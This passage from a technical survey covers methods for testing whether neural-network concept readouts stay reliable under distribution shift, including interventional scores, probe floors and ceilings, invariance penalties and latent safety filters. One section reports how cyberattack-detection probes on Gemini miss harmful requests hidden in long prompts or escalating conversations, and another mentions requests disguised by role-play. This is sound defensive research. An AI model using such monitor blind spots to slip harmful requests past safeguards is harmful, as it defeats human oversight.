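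A better reply is to require that φ also work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's IIA on the test sentences was low. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and even that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict the network's behaviour on untried inputs, which a contrived map is unlikely to do. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They found that features with a causal role in a model's behaviour were better than features chosen without regard to causes at predicting whether its answers would be correct on unfamiliar inputs.

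*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists other partial remedies, such as requiring each variable to have a separate part of the network and intervening on several variables at once. It acknowledges that these don't rule out contrived maps.

New inputs would correct the name of z1, because IIA for "person in the path" falls to 0.5 on roads where people and markings are unrelated. Restricting φ would not correct it, since z1 is already a single latent.

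Geiger and colleagues also adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. z1 carries 0.71 bits about people, and the system uses that information for braking. It is less clear whether z1 can misrepresent people, because when it is on at an empty crosswalk, one could say either that it has misrepresented people or that it has correctly detected paint. Geiger and colleagues observe that calling it wrong seems to require preferring one description of the computation over another that may fit better. A safety specification fixes the intended meaning beforehand, so z1 is wrong in this case.

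### Pairs of scenes that differ in one factor

To test tracking, researchers need pairs of scenes that differ in only one factor. If they add a person, the latent should change, and if they remove the markings, it should stay the same. Both tests are necessary because a latent that responds to every edit would pass the first test, and a latent that never changes would pass the second. A perfect latent for people changes in 100% of the pairs with an added person and 0% of the pairs with removed markings. For z1, the figures are 0% and 100%.

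Such a pair is a counterfactual, which describes what a particular scene would have been like if one thing had been different. Komanduri and colleagues give three steps for constructing one: infer the unobserved details, make the change, and compute the result. A simulator already has all the details, but a tool that edits a real photograph has to estimate them, such as what the street looks like behind a person it removes.

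### The interventional robustness score

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, turn the test with nuisance features into a score. For a latent z, a concept c and a nuisance n, they start with the deviation

d(g, h) = | E[z | do(c = g)] − E[z | do(c = g, n = h)] |

This is how far the latent's average moves when the concept stays at g and somebody sets the nuisance to h. They take the largest deviation over all values h and average it over the values g, weighted by how often each occurs. The interventional robustness score (IRS) is

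IRS = 1 − (average over g of max over h of d(g, h)) / D

where D is the largest deviation from the latent's overall average when somebody sets all the factors freely. A score of 1 means that the nuisance has no effect.

For z1 with people as the concept, E[z1 | do(c = g)] is 0.5 whether or not there is a person. Also setting the markings moves this expectation to 0 or 1, so the largest deviation is 0.5. D is also 0.5, so IRS is 0. With markings as the concept and people as the nuisance, IRS is 1.

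Taking the maximum makes the score sensitive to rare conditions. Suppose a latent detects people perfectly except in fog, when it is always off, and 1% of frames are foggy. If half of the frames contain a person, its accuracy is 99.5%. For frames with a person, the latent's average value is 0.99, and fog lowers this to 0, a deviation of 0.99. For frames without a person, the deviation is 0, so the average deviation is 0.495. D is 0.505, so IRS is only 0.02. This score is much closer to what a specification requires than an average over frames, although it still averages over the concept's values and over any factors that nobody has set.

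Suter and colleagues show how to estimate IRS from labelled recordings without new experiments. In the crosswalk example, one would reweight the frames that contain people so that markings are present in half of them. This works only if some frames show people without markings, and here the estimate relies heavily on the 2.5% that do. It also assumes that the factors don't cause each other, although they may have a common cause. Crosswalks probably violate this assumption, since people go to them to cross. Editing the frames avoids the problem, because adding markings to an image doesn't change whether people are in it.

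Suter and colleagues trained five kinds of variational autoencoder on pictures of simple shapes. The model with the highest IRS, 0.72, had the lowest score on a disentanglement measure based on feature importance. In another model, one latent seemed to track the size of the shape and ranked in the top third for disentanglement measured with mutual information, but its IRS was in the bottom 4% because moving or rotating the shape could change the latent's value considerably. They recommend using both types of score.

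IRS needs a companion measure because it measures stability and doesn't check that the latent responds to the concept. Suppose a latent detects darkness and half of the frames are dark. If the concept is people and the only nuisance is markings, the latent's IRS is 1, since changing the markings never affects the latent. Adding darkness to the list of nuisances would lower the score to 0, but the evaluator would have to think of including it.

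A long list of nuisances can require too many edits to test fully, since ten nuisances with five values each have almost ten million combinations. An edit can also change more than intended. A person added to a crosswalk covers some of the stripes and casts a shadow, so a latent might respond to either change. As with replaced image backgrounds, an unnatural-looking edit may disturb the encoder for reasons unrelated to the concept.

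### Changing one concept in driving scenes

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) carried out both kinds of experiment on driving scenes. They used the CARLA driving simulator to render sets of images that differ only in the presence, number, position or orientation of objects 5 to 50 metres away. The six models they tested each have fewer than 4 billion parameters, small enough for a car's computer. In each model, a vision encoder feeds its output to a language model that answers questions about the image.

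They trained linear probes on every layer to tell the versions of a scene apart and tested most of them in a simulated town not used for training. If z1 were a paint detector, it would fail this test. A probe on it would be right half of the time, because both images in a pair contain the same markings.

The results depended strongly on the concept and the distance:

- **Presence.** Probes could detect a pedestrian or a traffic barrel almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres, from the middle-to-late layers of the vision encoder onwards. They were less accurate at 30 to 50 metres.
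- **Count.** Probes could count up to four objects well at short distances, though not perfectly, and the middle layers of the language model improved the result.
- **Position.** When the researchers averaged activations over the whole image, probes on the vision encoder could hardly tell which of a truck's blinkers was on. In the middle layers of the language model, accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% of the way from chance to perfect, but only at short distances.
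- **Orientation.** No layer of any model gave a good readout of which way a pedestrian was walking from these averages. Bicycles were easier at close range, but not from 20 metres.

The probes don't show whether one readout keeps working as a pedestrian gets further away, because Theodoridis and colleagues trained a new probe for each distance. A safety filter would normally use the same readout at every distance, so its errors could be larger than the probes' errors.

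They also compared each model's answers with a probe on the last layer, using only the activations from which the model produces its answer. They call it a perceptual failure when both do badly and a cognitive failure when the probe succeeds but the model answers incorrectly. These are some of the results at 5 metres:

| Question | Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian ahead? | Qwen3-VL | 94.0% | 95.7% |
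| Which blinker is on? | InternVL3.5 | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | Ovis2.5 | 49.0% | 84.0% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | Qwen3-VL | 45.0% | 60.5% |

In a cognitive failure, a latent tracks the concept but the model doesn't use it properly. In the blinker result, for example, InternVL3.5 did no better than guessing, although a probe could decode the answer almost perfectly. Some of these gaps between probe and model accuracy may have more to do with vocabulary than with vision. Theodoridis and colleagues found that words similar to the right answer, such as variants of "none", can take probability away from it. In other cases, they suspect the probe relied on peculiarities of the simulated images.

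To test whether the models use the directions the probes found, the researchers added these directions to the activations and asked the models to describe the scene. For pedestrian presence, this changed the description as intended in 94% to 100% of valid cases, depending on the model. The researchers tried five strengths for each image and counted a success if any worked, which somewhat inflates these figures. For one model fine-tuned for driving, the method changed the number of pedestrians described in only 3 of 38 cases, although probes could read the number well. The side effects seem smaller than those Mueller and colleagues found for disentangled features, but the researchers checked only whether the rest of the description remained accurate.

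The probe directions for pedestrians and barrels were more similar to each other than to most directions for other concepts. Theodoridis and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes found a general concept of presence. This could be a problem for a specification about people, because a direction that partly represents the presence of any object may respond to a barrel. The pairs with pedestrians compare a person with an empty road, so they can't reveal this problem. Pairs that replace the person with a barrel would reveal it.

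The main limitation is that the images are synthetic. Probes trained at 5 metres in CARLA detected pedestrians in real images at a similar distance with 82% to 98% accuracy, depending on the model, but there were only 168 such images. The researchers didn't test position or orientation on real images.

### Alignment scores and human judgment

Researchers can also test whether a concept found in one model works in another. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) train sparse autoencoders on the latents of two models and distinguish two ways the results can match. Translation means that encoding an input with the first model's autoencoder and decoding it with the second's produces the second model's latents. Concept consistency means that both autoencoders give the input the same concept scores.

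The InterVenchA benchmark adapts existing tests of sparse autoencoders, including tests that intervene on concepts, to check whether concepts learned in one model transfer to another. It scores translation and consistency separately, then averages the two into an alignment score. The separate scores are useful because training for one property did not reliably produce the other in the paper's experiments.

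They then checked the alignment score against human judgment. Annotators saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model and chose which of two other sets of images came from the matching feature in the other model. The odds of a correct choice were 1.50 times as high for features with high alignment scores as for features with low ones, and 2.75 times as high as for features from autoencoders trained without any alignment. If annotators were right half the time for features trained without alignment, they would be right about 65% of the time for low scores and 73% for high scores.

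So the score reflects something that people can see, although the effect is moderate. People judged whether two sets of strongly activating images looked alike, not whether a feature's name was accurate. For example, two driving models trained on the same footage could both have a feature for crosswalk markings. In each model, the images that activate this feature most strongly would show crosswalks, mostly with people on them, and annotators would easily match the two sets.

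## Measuring concept readouts under deliberate distribution shift

Tests with paired scenes change one thing at a time, but on a new road many things change at once, including how often people and crosswalk markings appear together. To test whether a readout stays accurate under such changes, researchers train it, freeze it, and score it on labelled data from several environments.

### Scoring a fixed readout

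Fixing a readout means fixing its weights, offset and threshold. Choosing a new threshold for each city would overstate the accuracy of a real car, which uses one threshold everywhere. The researchers then report accuracy in every environment.

In the crosswalk example, z1 is right in 95% of frames on the training roads. It is right in 50% of frames in a town where people and markings are independent, and in 5% in a town where the correlation has the same strength but the opposite sign. The average over the three places is 50%, so reporting only the average would hide the 95% error rate in the last town.

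Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across a finer set of groups, usually defined by combinations of the concept and a nuisance feature. The example has four groups: people with markings, people without markings, empty roads with markings, and empty roads without markings. z1 is always wrong about people without markings, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. An engineer could find this out from the training footage without visiting a new town.

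Measuring worst-group accuracy requires labeling the markings first, and the most informative groups are small. Only 25 out of 1,000 training frames show a person without markings. If a readout is right in 90% of such frames, its score on a sample of 25 has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. But if another town differs only in how common the four groups are, accuracy there can't be lower than in the worst group. Snow would break this guarantee because it changes what the frames within each group look like.

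The leave-one-environment-out score is for readouts trained on several environments. With data from five cities, engineers train a readout on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this with each city as the test city. Suppose people and markings agree in 95% of frames in four of the cities and in 50% in the other. A readout based on z1 then scores 95% four times and 50% once. The lowest score should be reported along with the mean, because the mean of 86% doesn't show how poorly the readout does in one city. These scores describe the training procedure, since each comes from a different readout trained on four cities, and engineers would train the final readout on all five.

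### Why accuracy drops

A drop can have three causes:

- The readout relied on a correlate that no longer accompanies the concept.
- The latent encodes the concept differently in the new environment, so the old weights no longer fit.
- The new data carry less information about the concept, for example because fog hides people from the camera.

Refitting the readout on labelled data from the new environment helps to tell these apart, as does fitting one readout to both environments together. It also helps to know a floor, the best score possible from simple inputs such as the markings alone, and a ceiling, the best score possible from everything the encoder receives.

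| Cause | Refitted readout | Ceiling in the new environment | One readout for both environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout relied on a correlate, but the latent also contains the concept | well above the floor | high | about as good as two separate readouts |
| Readout relied on a correlate, and the latent contains nothing else | at the floor | high | no better than the correlate |
| Latent encodes the concept differently | well above the floor | high | worse than two separate readouts |
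| Data carry less information | near the ceiling | low | about as good as two separate readouts |

Refitting a probe can be misleading without a floor to compare it with. In the town with the reversed correlation, a refitted probe gives z1 a negative weight and scores 95%. The markings alone also predict people with 95% accuracy there, so the refitted probe is at the floor and z1 still encodes only the markings. Without that comparison, the encoder would seem to represent people differently in this town, because one readout for both places scores only 50%.

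Any of three faults makes a specification about people fail, and each needs a different repair. If the readout is bad, an engineer can replace it fairly easily. If the latent lacks the concept, the encoder needs retraining. If the images lack it, the car needs a better sensor.

### Floors and ceilings

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses the floor and ceiling to rescale probe scores:

share recovered = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

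He calls the denominator the headroom. The floor is 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T), where T is the quantity to predict and O is the simple inputs. The ceiling uses the same formula with all the inputs in place of O.

The main experiment used small transformers that had to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. Each study i reports an estimate and a sampling variance σᵢ². The true effect also varies from study to study, with a variance τ² that the model never sees. The best weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the model has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. Garg probed the hidden states for τ² and for the logarithm of the total weight. For the total weight, the floor is how well the sampling variances alone can predict it. Garg generated the data himself, so he could compute the floors and ceilings exactly.

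He then changed the data so that most of the variation came from sampling noise instead of differences between studies. For the largest model, the results were:

| Quantity | Data | Probe R² | Floor | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight (log) | as in training | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Total weight (log) | shifted | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| τ² | as in training | 0.64 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
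| τ² | shifted | 0.34 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Most of the drop in R² therefore comes from lower ceilings. The noisier estimates contain less information about τ², and the probes recover about the same share of what remains. Headroom can also shrink when the target depends less on the hidden variable, which raises the floor, but that effect was small here. Conditional probing, which measures how much the latent adds to a baseline, would have been misleading because the gain roughly halved for both quantities but hardly changed relative to the headroom.

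Garg concludes that the data lost information and the representation did not degrade. The ceilings support this for what a probe can extract, but the transformers' own predictions did get worse. After the shift, their error was 12 to 15 times as large as before. It went from within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that knows τ² to 2.1 to 2.6 times that estimator's error. Some of this gap is unavoidable because τ² is harder to infer after the shift, but the comparison doesn't show how much. A steady share is evidence about a fixed readout only if it comes from a fixed probe, since a probe refitted in each condition could use different weights each time.

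Nobody can compute an exact ceiling for street scenes. One could estimate it with the best available detector or with human raters who see only the images, but either may miss something, and an underestimated ceiling makes the share look too high. Floors are easier to estimate. Garg computed them for several published probes on language models, using only short sequences of letters or words from the input text. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and income level had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but the floors were 0.92 to 0.98. By contrast, probes for whether a statement is true still scored 0.97 when researchers trained them on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish–English translations. The floor for this test was 0.49, so the probes can't have relied on wording that the two datasets share.

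### Signals that survive when the readout fails

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict from a language model's internal states whether its output is correct. They kept the number of training examples at 1,800 and varied how much the training data differed from the test data. Their score measures how well a probe ranks outputs for rejection. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a negative score is worse than random.

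These are averages over three question-answering datasets with short answers, for the model Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Trained on the same dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out | Trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Small neural network, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Hybrid of a probe and the model's own probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
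| Model's own probability for its answer, no training | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The two layers look similar until the data change. The leave-one-out score can also greatly overstate robustness. The hybrid method seems perfectly robust on that test, where its training data include other question-answering datasets, but it loses most of its advantage over chance when trained only on summaries. No probe trained on other tasks did better than the model's own probability. For longer outputs, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.03 in the leave-one-out test.

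Linear probes still worked reasonably well when the researchers trained and tested them on each dataset separately. On biomedical questions, for example, a linear probe's predictions had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.35 when it was trained on the same dataset, −0.07 in the leave-one-out test, and −0.09 when it was trained on other tasks. Stacey and colleagues infer that the information remains in the hidden states but its relation to correctness changes.

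This is plausible, but a good refitted score could also come from a correlate specific to the dataset. In the biomedical data, bare yes-or-no answers formed a separate cluster and had low correctness scores, so a probe could get some of its score by detecting short answers. Stacey and colleagues found that separating these answers from the rest was not enough for good performance, so detecting them can't explain the whole score. A baseline computed only from the length and wording of the answers would show how much of the score they explain.

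The labels can also cause a drop. Most tests used an automatic score of factual consistency as the label for correctness. When Stacey and colleagues instead used a language model's judgments for both training and testing, the probe for biomedical questions scored 0.69 when trained on the same dataset and 0.46 when trained on other tasks. The same probes did little better than chance, or worse, when tested against the consistency score. One should therefore check that the concept is defined the same way in every environment before attributing a drop to the latent.

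### Longer inputs than in training

Some drops come from how a readout combines its inputs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on short prompts, on long prompts that hid a request among whole code repositories, and on conversations that gradually became malicious. The miss rates at a fixed threshold were:

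| Probe | Short prompts | Long prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the input | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention-weighted | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention-weighted, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |

The linear probe scores every token (a word or part of one) and averages the scores, so a harmful sentence hardly changes the average in a very long prompt. Training on long inputs solved this problem but made training 22 times as expensive. Taking the highest score from any short stretch of the input instead reduced misses on long prompts to 3.0% without long training data.

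Conversations were harder for the probes, even though all of them had some conversations in their training data. Adding an environment to the training set evidently doesn't guarantee a good readout there. Reporting only misses would also be a mistake, because a probe that picked out the highest-scoring single tokens missed 0.4% of attacks in long prompts but raised false alarms on 7.8% of ordinary long prompts.

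### Training for invariance

If several environments are available for training, one can use them to discourage the readout from relying on correlates. Let L_e be the readout's average loss in environment e, here the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises. An invariance penalty is a term added to this loss that grows when the readout behaves differently across environments. Three common ideas are:

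- V-REx penalises the variance of L_e over the environments.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to the environments with the highest loss. A related penalty is the gap between the highest L_e and the average.
- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) multiplies the readout's output, before its conversion to a probability, by a number η. It penalises the average of d_e², where d_e is the slope of L_e at η = 1. The slope is zero in every environment only if no environment would benefit from a slightly more or less confident readout.

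Suppose people and markings are both present or both absent in 95% of frames in Phoenix and 70% in Oslo. The probe from the training roads gives a 95% probability of a person when markings are in view and 5% otherwise. Its loss, in natural-log units, is 0.20 in Phoenix and 0.93 in Oslo. The variance of the two losses is 0.14, the gap between the larger loss and their mean is 0.37, and the IRM penalty is 0.27. A detector of people that works equally well in both cities would score 0 on all three, so training would tend to favour it.

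This depends on how one chooses the environments. Suppose the engineers instead use the training footage and define the environments as "roads with markings" and "roads without markings". The probe is then right in 95% of frames in each environment. Its losses are equal, its confidence matches its accuracy in both, and all three penalties are 0, even though it detects only paint. The penalties can help only if the strength of the correlation differs between environments.

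### A shared direction with residuals

Penalties of this kind look for one direction that works everywhere. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, argue that this may be asking too much, because a model may encode the same concept somewhat differently in different contexts. Their method, CARE, gives each environment its own direction but divides it into two parts. For latents z in environment e, the score is

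w₀ · z + u_e · z + b

where w₀ is a direction shared by all environments and u_e is a residual that applies only to e. Both have length 1, and u_e is perpendicular to w₀, so it can't duplicate the shared part.

CARE fits all the directions together so that the combined score predicts the label in each environment. An optional second loss trains each residual to predict the label by itself, which keeps it from becoming useless. Another option is to add one of the invariance penalties to the shared direction. After training, the shared readout uses only w₀, so it can be used when the environment is unknown. The combined readout adds the residual for the current environment.

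One test resembles the crosswalk example almost exactly. The concept was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the environments were simple subjects ("The grandfather") and subjects with a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). In training, the type of sentence indicated the right answer 95% of the time. Karlekar and colleagues then tested the readouts with the same correlation, with none, and with the reversed correlation. A readout that detected only relative clauses would score 95%, 50% and 5%. The accuracies, in percent, were:

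| Model and correlation | Difference in means | Logistic regression | V-REx | CARE, shared | CARE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (layer 10), same | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.6 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| GPT-2 (layer 10), none | 50.0 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GPT-2 (layer 10), reversed | 6.0 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2B, same | 93.3 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Gemma-2B, none | 50.0 | 51.2 | 51.0 | 82.0 | 54.3 |
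| Gemma-2B, reversed | 6.0 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 68.5 | 12.8 |
| Ministral-3B, same | 93.3 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 99.0 | 93.3 |
| Ministral-3B, none | 50.0 | 50.5 | 50.6 | 89.7 | 50.0 |
| Ministral-3B, reversed | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 79.4 | 6.1 |

The difference in means (the average latent for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones) behaves almost exactly like a detector of relative clauses. Logistic regression is hardly better, and training a single direction with IRM or GroupDRO didn't help much either. The environments are the two values of the nuisance feature. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, a clause detector has no invariance penalty, just like the paint detector on roads with and without markings.

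The combined readout also failed on Gemma and Ministral, even though it had the environment as an input. This is probably because 95% of the training sentences with a relative clause had the same label, so the residual for that environment could score well by always favouring that label. Information about the environment therefore doesn't always help. For example, a driving model given the information that a road has no markings might predict with even more confidence that nobody is on it.

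For toxicity, each environment contained statements about one group. Statements about LGBTQ people made up 65% of the training data, and seven other groups made up 5% each. On Ministral-3B, the shared readout was 87.2% accurate on test data with the same mix, 83.1% on an even mix, and 79.0% on average when another group made up 65%. Logistic regression scored 78.4%, 74.1% and 72.6%. On a late layer of GPT-2, the combined readout scored 76.4%, 71.2% and 68.5%, compared with 64.8%, 63.0% and 61.1% for logistic regression. This is a milder test because it changes how common the groups are without reversing a correlation. In a separate test on groups absent from training, the shared readout had the highest average accuracy on every model and layer tested.

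The method did not work everywhere. In one test, the concept was whether a request is harmful, and the environments were plain requests and requests disguised by role-play or similar tricks. Under the reversed correlation, the shared readout scored only 44.5% on one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, though this was still better than any of the alternatives.

Across ten combinations of task, model and layer, the shared readout averaged 84.5% accuracy without a penalty, about 88% with V-REx, 89% to 90% with the gap penalty and 71% with IRM. Penalty strength made little difference. These averages appear to come from data with the training correlations, so they don't show which penalty is best under shift.

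It is also unclear why CARE does better. Karlekar and colleagues repeated the singular-or-plural test after randomly flipping half of the environment labels, so the labels contained no information about sentence type. Under the reversed correlation, the shared readout still scored 75.0% on Ministral and 88.0% on GPT-2, compared with 77.6% and 83.5% with the correct labels. They interpret this as a sign that the shared direction is stable, but it also means the environment labels can't explain most of the improvement over logistic regression. Perhaps the residuals absorb the correlate even when the labels are meaningless, or the fixed length of the directions matters. If so, the method may work without anyone identifying the nuisance feature in advance. That would be very useful for crosswalks and is worth testing.

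The study also confirms that influence on the output is poor evidence of a good readout. When the correlation was reversed, the difference in means classified GPT-2's subjects correctly only 6% of the time. Yet changing the latents along this direction made the wrong verb about three times as probable as the right one.

### Concepts with no single direction

Karlekar and colleagues propose checking whether the residuals contain part of the concept by swapping them, so that each input gets the residual for a different environment, and measuring how much accuracy falls. They tested this on artificial data for which they knew the answer. Swapping made almost no difference when one shared direction encoded the whole concept, but accuracy fell sharply when the two environments had conflicting directions. In the second case, the best single direction reached only 58% accuracy under the reversed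 correlation, while the combined readouts reached 92% to 96%.

The results on real language models are less clear. Outside GPT-2, the shared readout was usually more accurate than the combined one when the correlation changed, so these tests give little evidence that the concepts lack a common direction. The residuals were more useful for changing the models' behaviour than for reading the concepts.

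If a concept really has no single direction, a specification can still use a fixed readout, because a readout can be any function of the latent. It could first identify the environment and then apply the weights for it. Its error is then limited by

Q(wrong label) ≤ Q(wrong environment) + Q(right environment, wrong label)

The environment becomes another concept that someone has to define, label and test under shift. A small neural network could replace both steps, but it would need more labelled data and might rely on new correlates.

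Alternatively, one phrase may cover several concepts. A model might represent pedestrians, wheelchair users and road workers differently, although people would call any of them a "person in the path". Engineers could then set a separate limit on the miss rate for each group, so that good results for pedestrians can't hide bad ones for wheelchair users. But separate readouts need labelled examples of every case. In a city where nobody has collected any, there is no residual to add to the shared direction, so the car has to rely on that direction alone, even though its errors in that city are unknown.

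## Whether safe and unsafe states share a latent

Refitting a readout for a new city can only help if the latents there still differ between situations with and without a person in the path. So one can check which world states the encoder maps to the same latent, instead of scoring one readout. Much of this work comes from robotics, where some safety systems get their information about the world only from a world model's latents.

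### Fibers

The fiber of a latent value z is the set of all world states that the encoder maps to z:

Φ⁻¹(z) = {x : Φ(x) = z}

The crosswalk latent z1 has two values, so it has two fibers. One contains every state with markings in view, and the other contains the rest. Both include states with a person in the path and states without one.

If a safe state and an unsafe state share a latent, the pointwise claim is false for every readout of z1. Suppose Φ(x) = Φ(x′), but c(x) = 1 and c(x′) = 0. A readout r depends only on the latent, so r(Φ(x)) = r(Φ(x′)). It gives both states the same label and is wrong about one of them.

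Conversely, if every fiber in a domain D contains only one label, the readout that returns each fiber's label is right everywhere in D. That readout might be extremely complicated, and nobody may know how to find it.

Mootz and colleagues apply the same argument to a filter that receives a latent and a proposed action. If a safe and an unsafe state share a latent, neither a larger classifier nor a monitor that checks the world model's predictions can tell them apart, because each gets the same input for both states.

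### What the sensor missed and what the encoder dropped

A street with a person hidden behind a van and the same street with nobody there map to the same latent, because the camera records the same image in both cases. Separating the two states requires another sensor, or earlier frames that show the person walking behind the van.

The camera records a person on a road without markings, but the crosswalk model's encoder discards that information. A second encoder could recover it from the same image. Checking whether the observations differ is therefore useful before deciding what to repair. If two scenes have different images but the same latent, a better encoder may be enough to tell them apart.

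### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

To decide when a latent safety filter should override a robot's policy, Nakamura and colleagues compute a value for each latent that tells whether the robot can still avoid failure. With ℓ(z) for the output of the failure classifier, which is negative for failures, the value is

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′)}

where z′ is the next latent that the world model predicts for action a. V is negative if the robot has already failed or is going to fail whatever it does. For example, if a robot yanks an open bag of sweets upwards, a spill may be unavoidable before any sweets have left the bag. The filter lets the robot follow its usual policy while V is positive and otherwise switches to the action with the best predicted value.

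This works only if the latent contains what determines safety. Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways it may not. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the current state is safe. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it happens, but the model can't anticipate it from the observations.

The paper's example of an estimation gap is a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and has to lift the pan before it overheats. An infrared camera shows the temperature directly, while an ordinary camera shows only indirect signs, such as melting. A linear probe on the latents from the ordinary camera had an accuracy of 0.87, but the normalised mutual information was only 0.22, meaning that the latent removed an estimated 22% of the uncertainty about safety.

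The accuracy is misleading because unsafe states were rare. In a related test on the same task, about 10% of the samples were unsafe, so always answering "safe" would score about 90%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe samples, was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. If 10% of the probe's samples were also unsafe, these figures imply that it detected only about a third of the unsafe ones.

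The F1 score can hide the same problem. With five frames of history, the camera-only model had an F1 of 0.92 for recognising the current state when "safe" was the concept to detect, but the same counts give an F1 of about 0.61 for "unsafe". The errors were mostly false alarms, and the model missed almost no unsafe states.

Kim and colleagues then ran a safety filter on the robot 20 times. With the camera-only model, the filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of the trials. This model raised too many false alarms, including wrong predictions that lifting the pan would lead to a failure, so the filter never learned to lift it reliably. A third model also received only ordinary images, but it was trained to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan every time, although it still couldn't detect when the wax was about to overheat and tended to intervene too early.

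In a simulated version, a vehicle starts on a hot region of the floor, and ordinary images don't show that it has overheated until it leaves. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the hot region, where it overheated without the camera showing any damage. The filter with infrared images drove the vehicle off in time.

In the test for prediction gaps, the robot poured from an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. When a sequence of actions caused a spill, the model had rated a spill as unlikely over half the time. Full and empty bottles can look the same, so the same images and actions can lead to different outcomes. Errors in the predicted dynamics can have a similar effect. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that an over-optimistic model may predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions and so delay the filter's intervention.

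### The fiber defect

A yes-or-no label gives a near miss and a fatal collision the same value. Certificates in control engineering often use a degree of safety instead, so that a small error only reduces the safety margin. Let h(x) be the degree of safety of state x, negative if x is unsafe. For a car, h could be the distance to the nearest person in the path minus the braking distance.

A common way to prove safety is to use a barrier function φ, which is positive in a safe region, and a controller that never lets φ fall below zero. If φ is a function of the latent, however, the proof applies to the latent model and has to be transferred to the physical system.

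Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out conditions for this transfer. They count a latent value as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. They also add a margin for errors in the latent dynamics. φ can drop below zero, but not below −Lγ/α, where L is the steepest slope of φ, γ is the largest gap between the latent's true motion and the model's prediction, and α is a constant that limits how fast the controller may let φ fall.

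Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, calculate a second margin, for states that share a latent. They choose a reference state x_z on each fiber and define the fiber defect as the most by which another reachable state on the fiber can be less safe:

D(z) = max over reachable x in Φ⁻¹(z) of [h(x_z) − h(x)]

Suppose the engineers have made sure that φ(z) is at most h(x_z). Then every reachable state on the fiber satisfies

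h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z) ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

With both margins, the true degree of safety never falls below −(Lγ/α + D̄), where D̄ is the largest defect on any fiber. To guarantee that h stays above zero, the filter has to enforce a stricter barrier that includes these margins.

For z1, the margin is as large as the entire range of h. Suppose the car needs 20 metres to brake and its sensors reach 100 metres. Then h is 80 on an empty road and −20 with a person directly in front of the car. Without markings, both states have z1 = 0, so the defect is 100 when the empty road is the reference. Since φ can be at most 80 at z1 = 0, the guarantee is only that h is at least −20, which is true of every state.

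Computing the defect requires the true state. The states on a fiber have the same latent by definition, so nothing calculated from the latent can show how much they differ in safety. *Latent Safety Filters* illustrates this with a pole balanced on a cart that must stay on a track extending 2 metres to each side. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it changes. In two simulated runs, the pole started at the same angle but the cart had different positions and speeds. The latents and the controller's actions were identical throughout, yet one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0. The latent model's predictions were exact, so a monitor for prediction errors would have found none in either run.

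Hidden information matters less if its effect on safety is limited. The defect stays finite if differences in the hidden part of the state shrink over time, for example because of friction. If the differences grow without limit and safety keeps falling as they do, no certificate based on the latent can exist.

*Latent Safety Filters* also tested learned encoders for the cart and pole, each with two latents. Half were trained with an extra objective of making the cart's position readable from the latents. The median estimated defect was 0.803 without this objective and 0.032 with it, on a scale where h is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends. The latent model's error did not reflect this difference and was even slightly larger, on average, for the encoders with the smaller defects.

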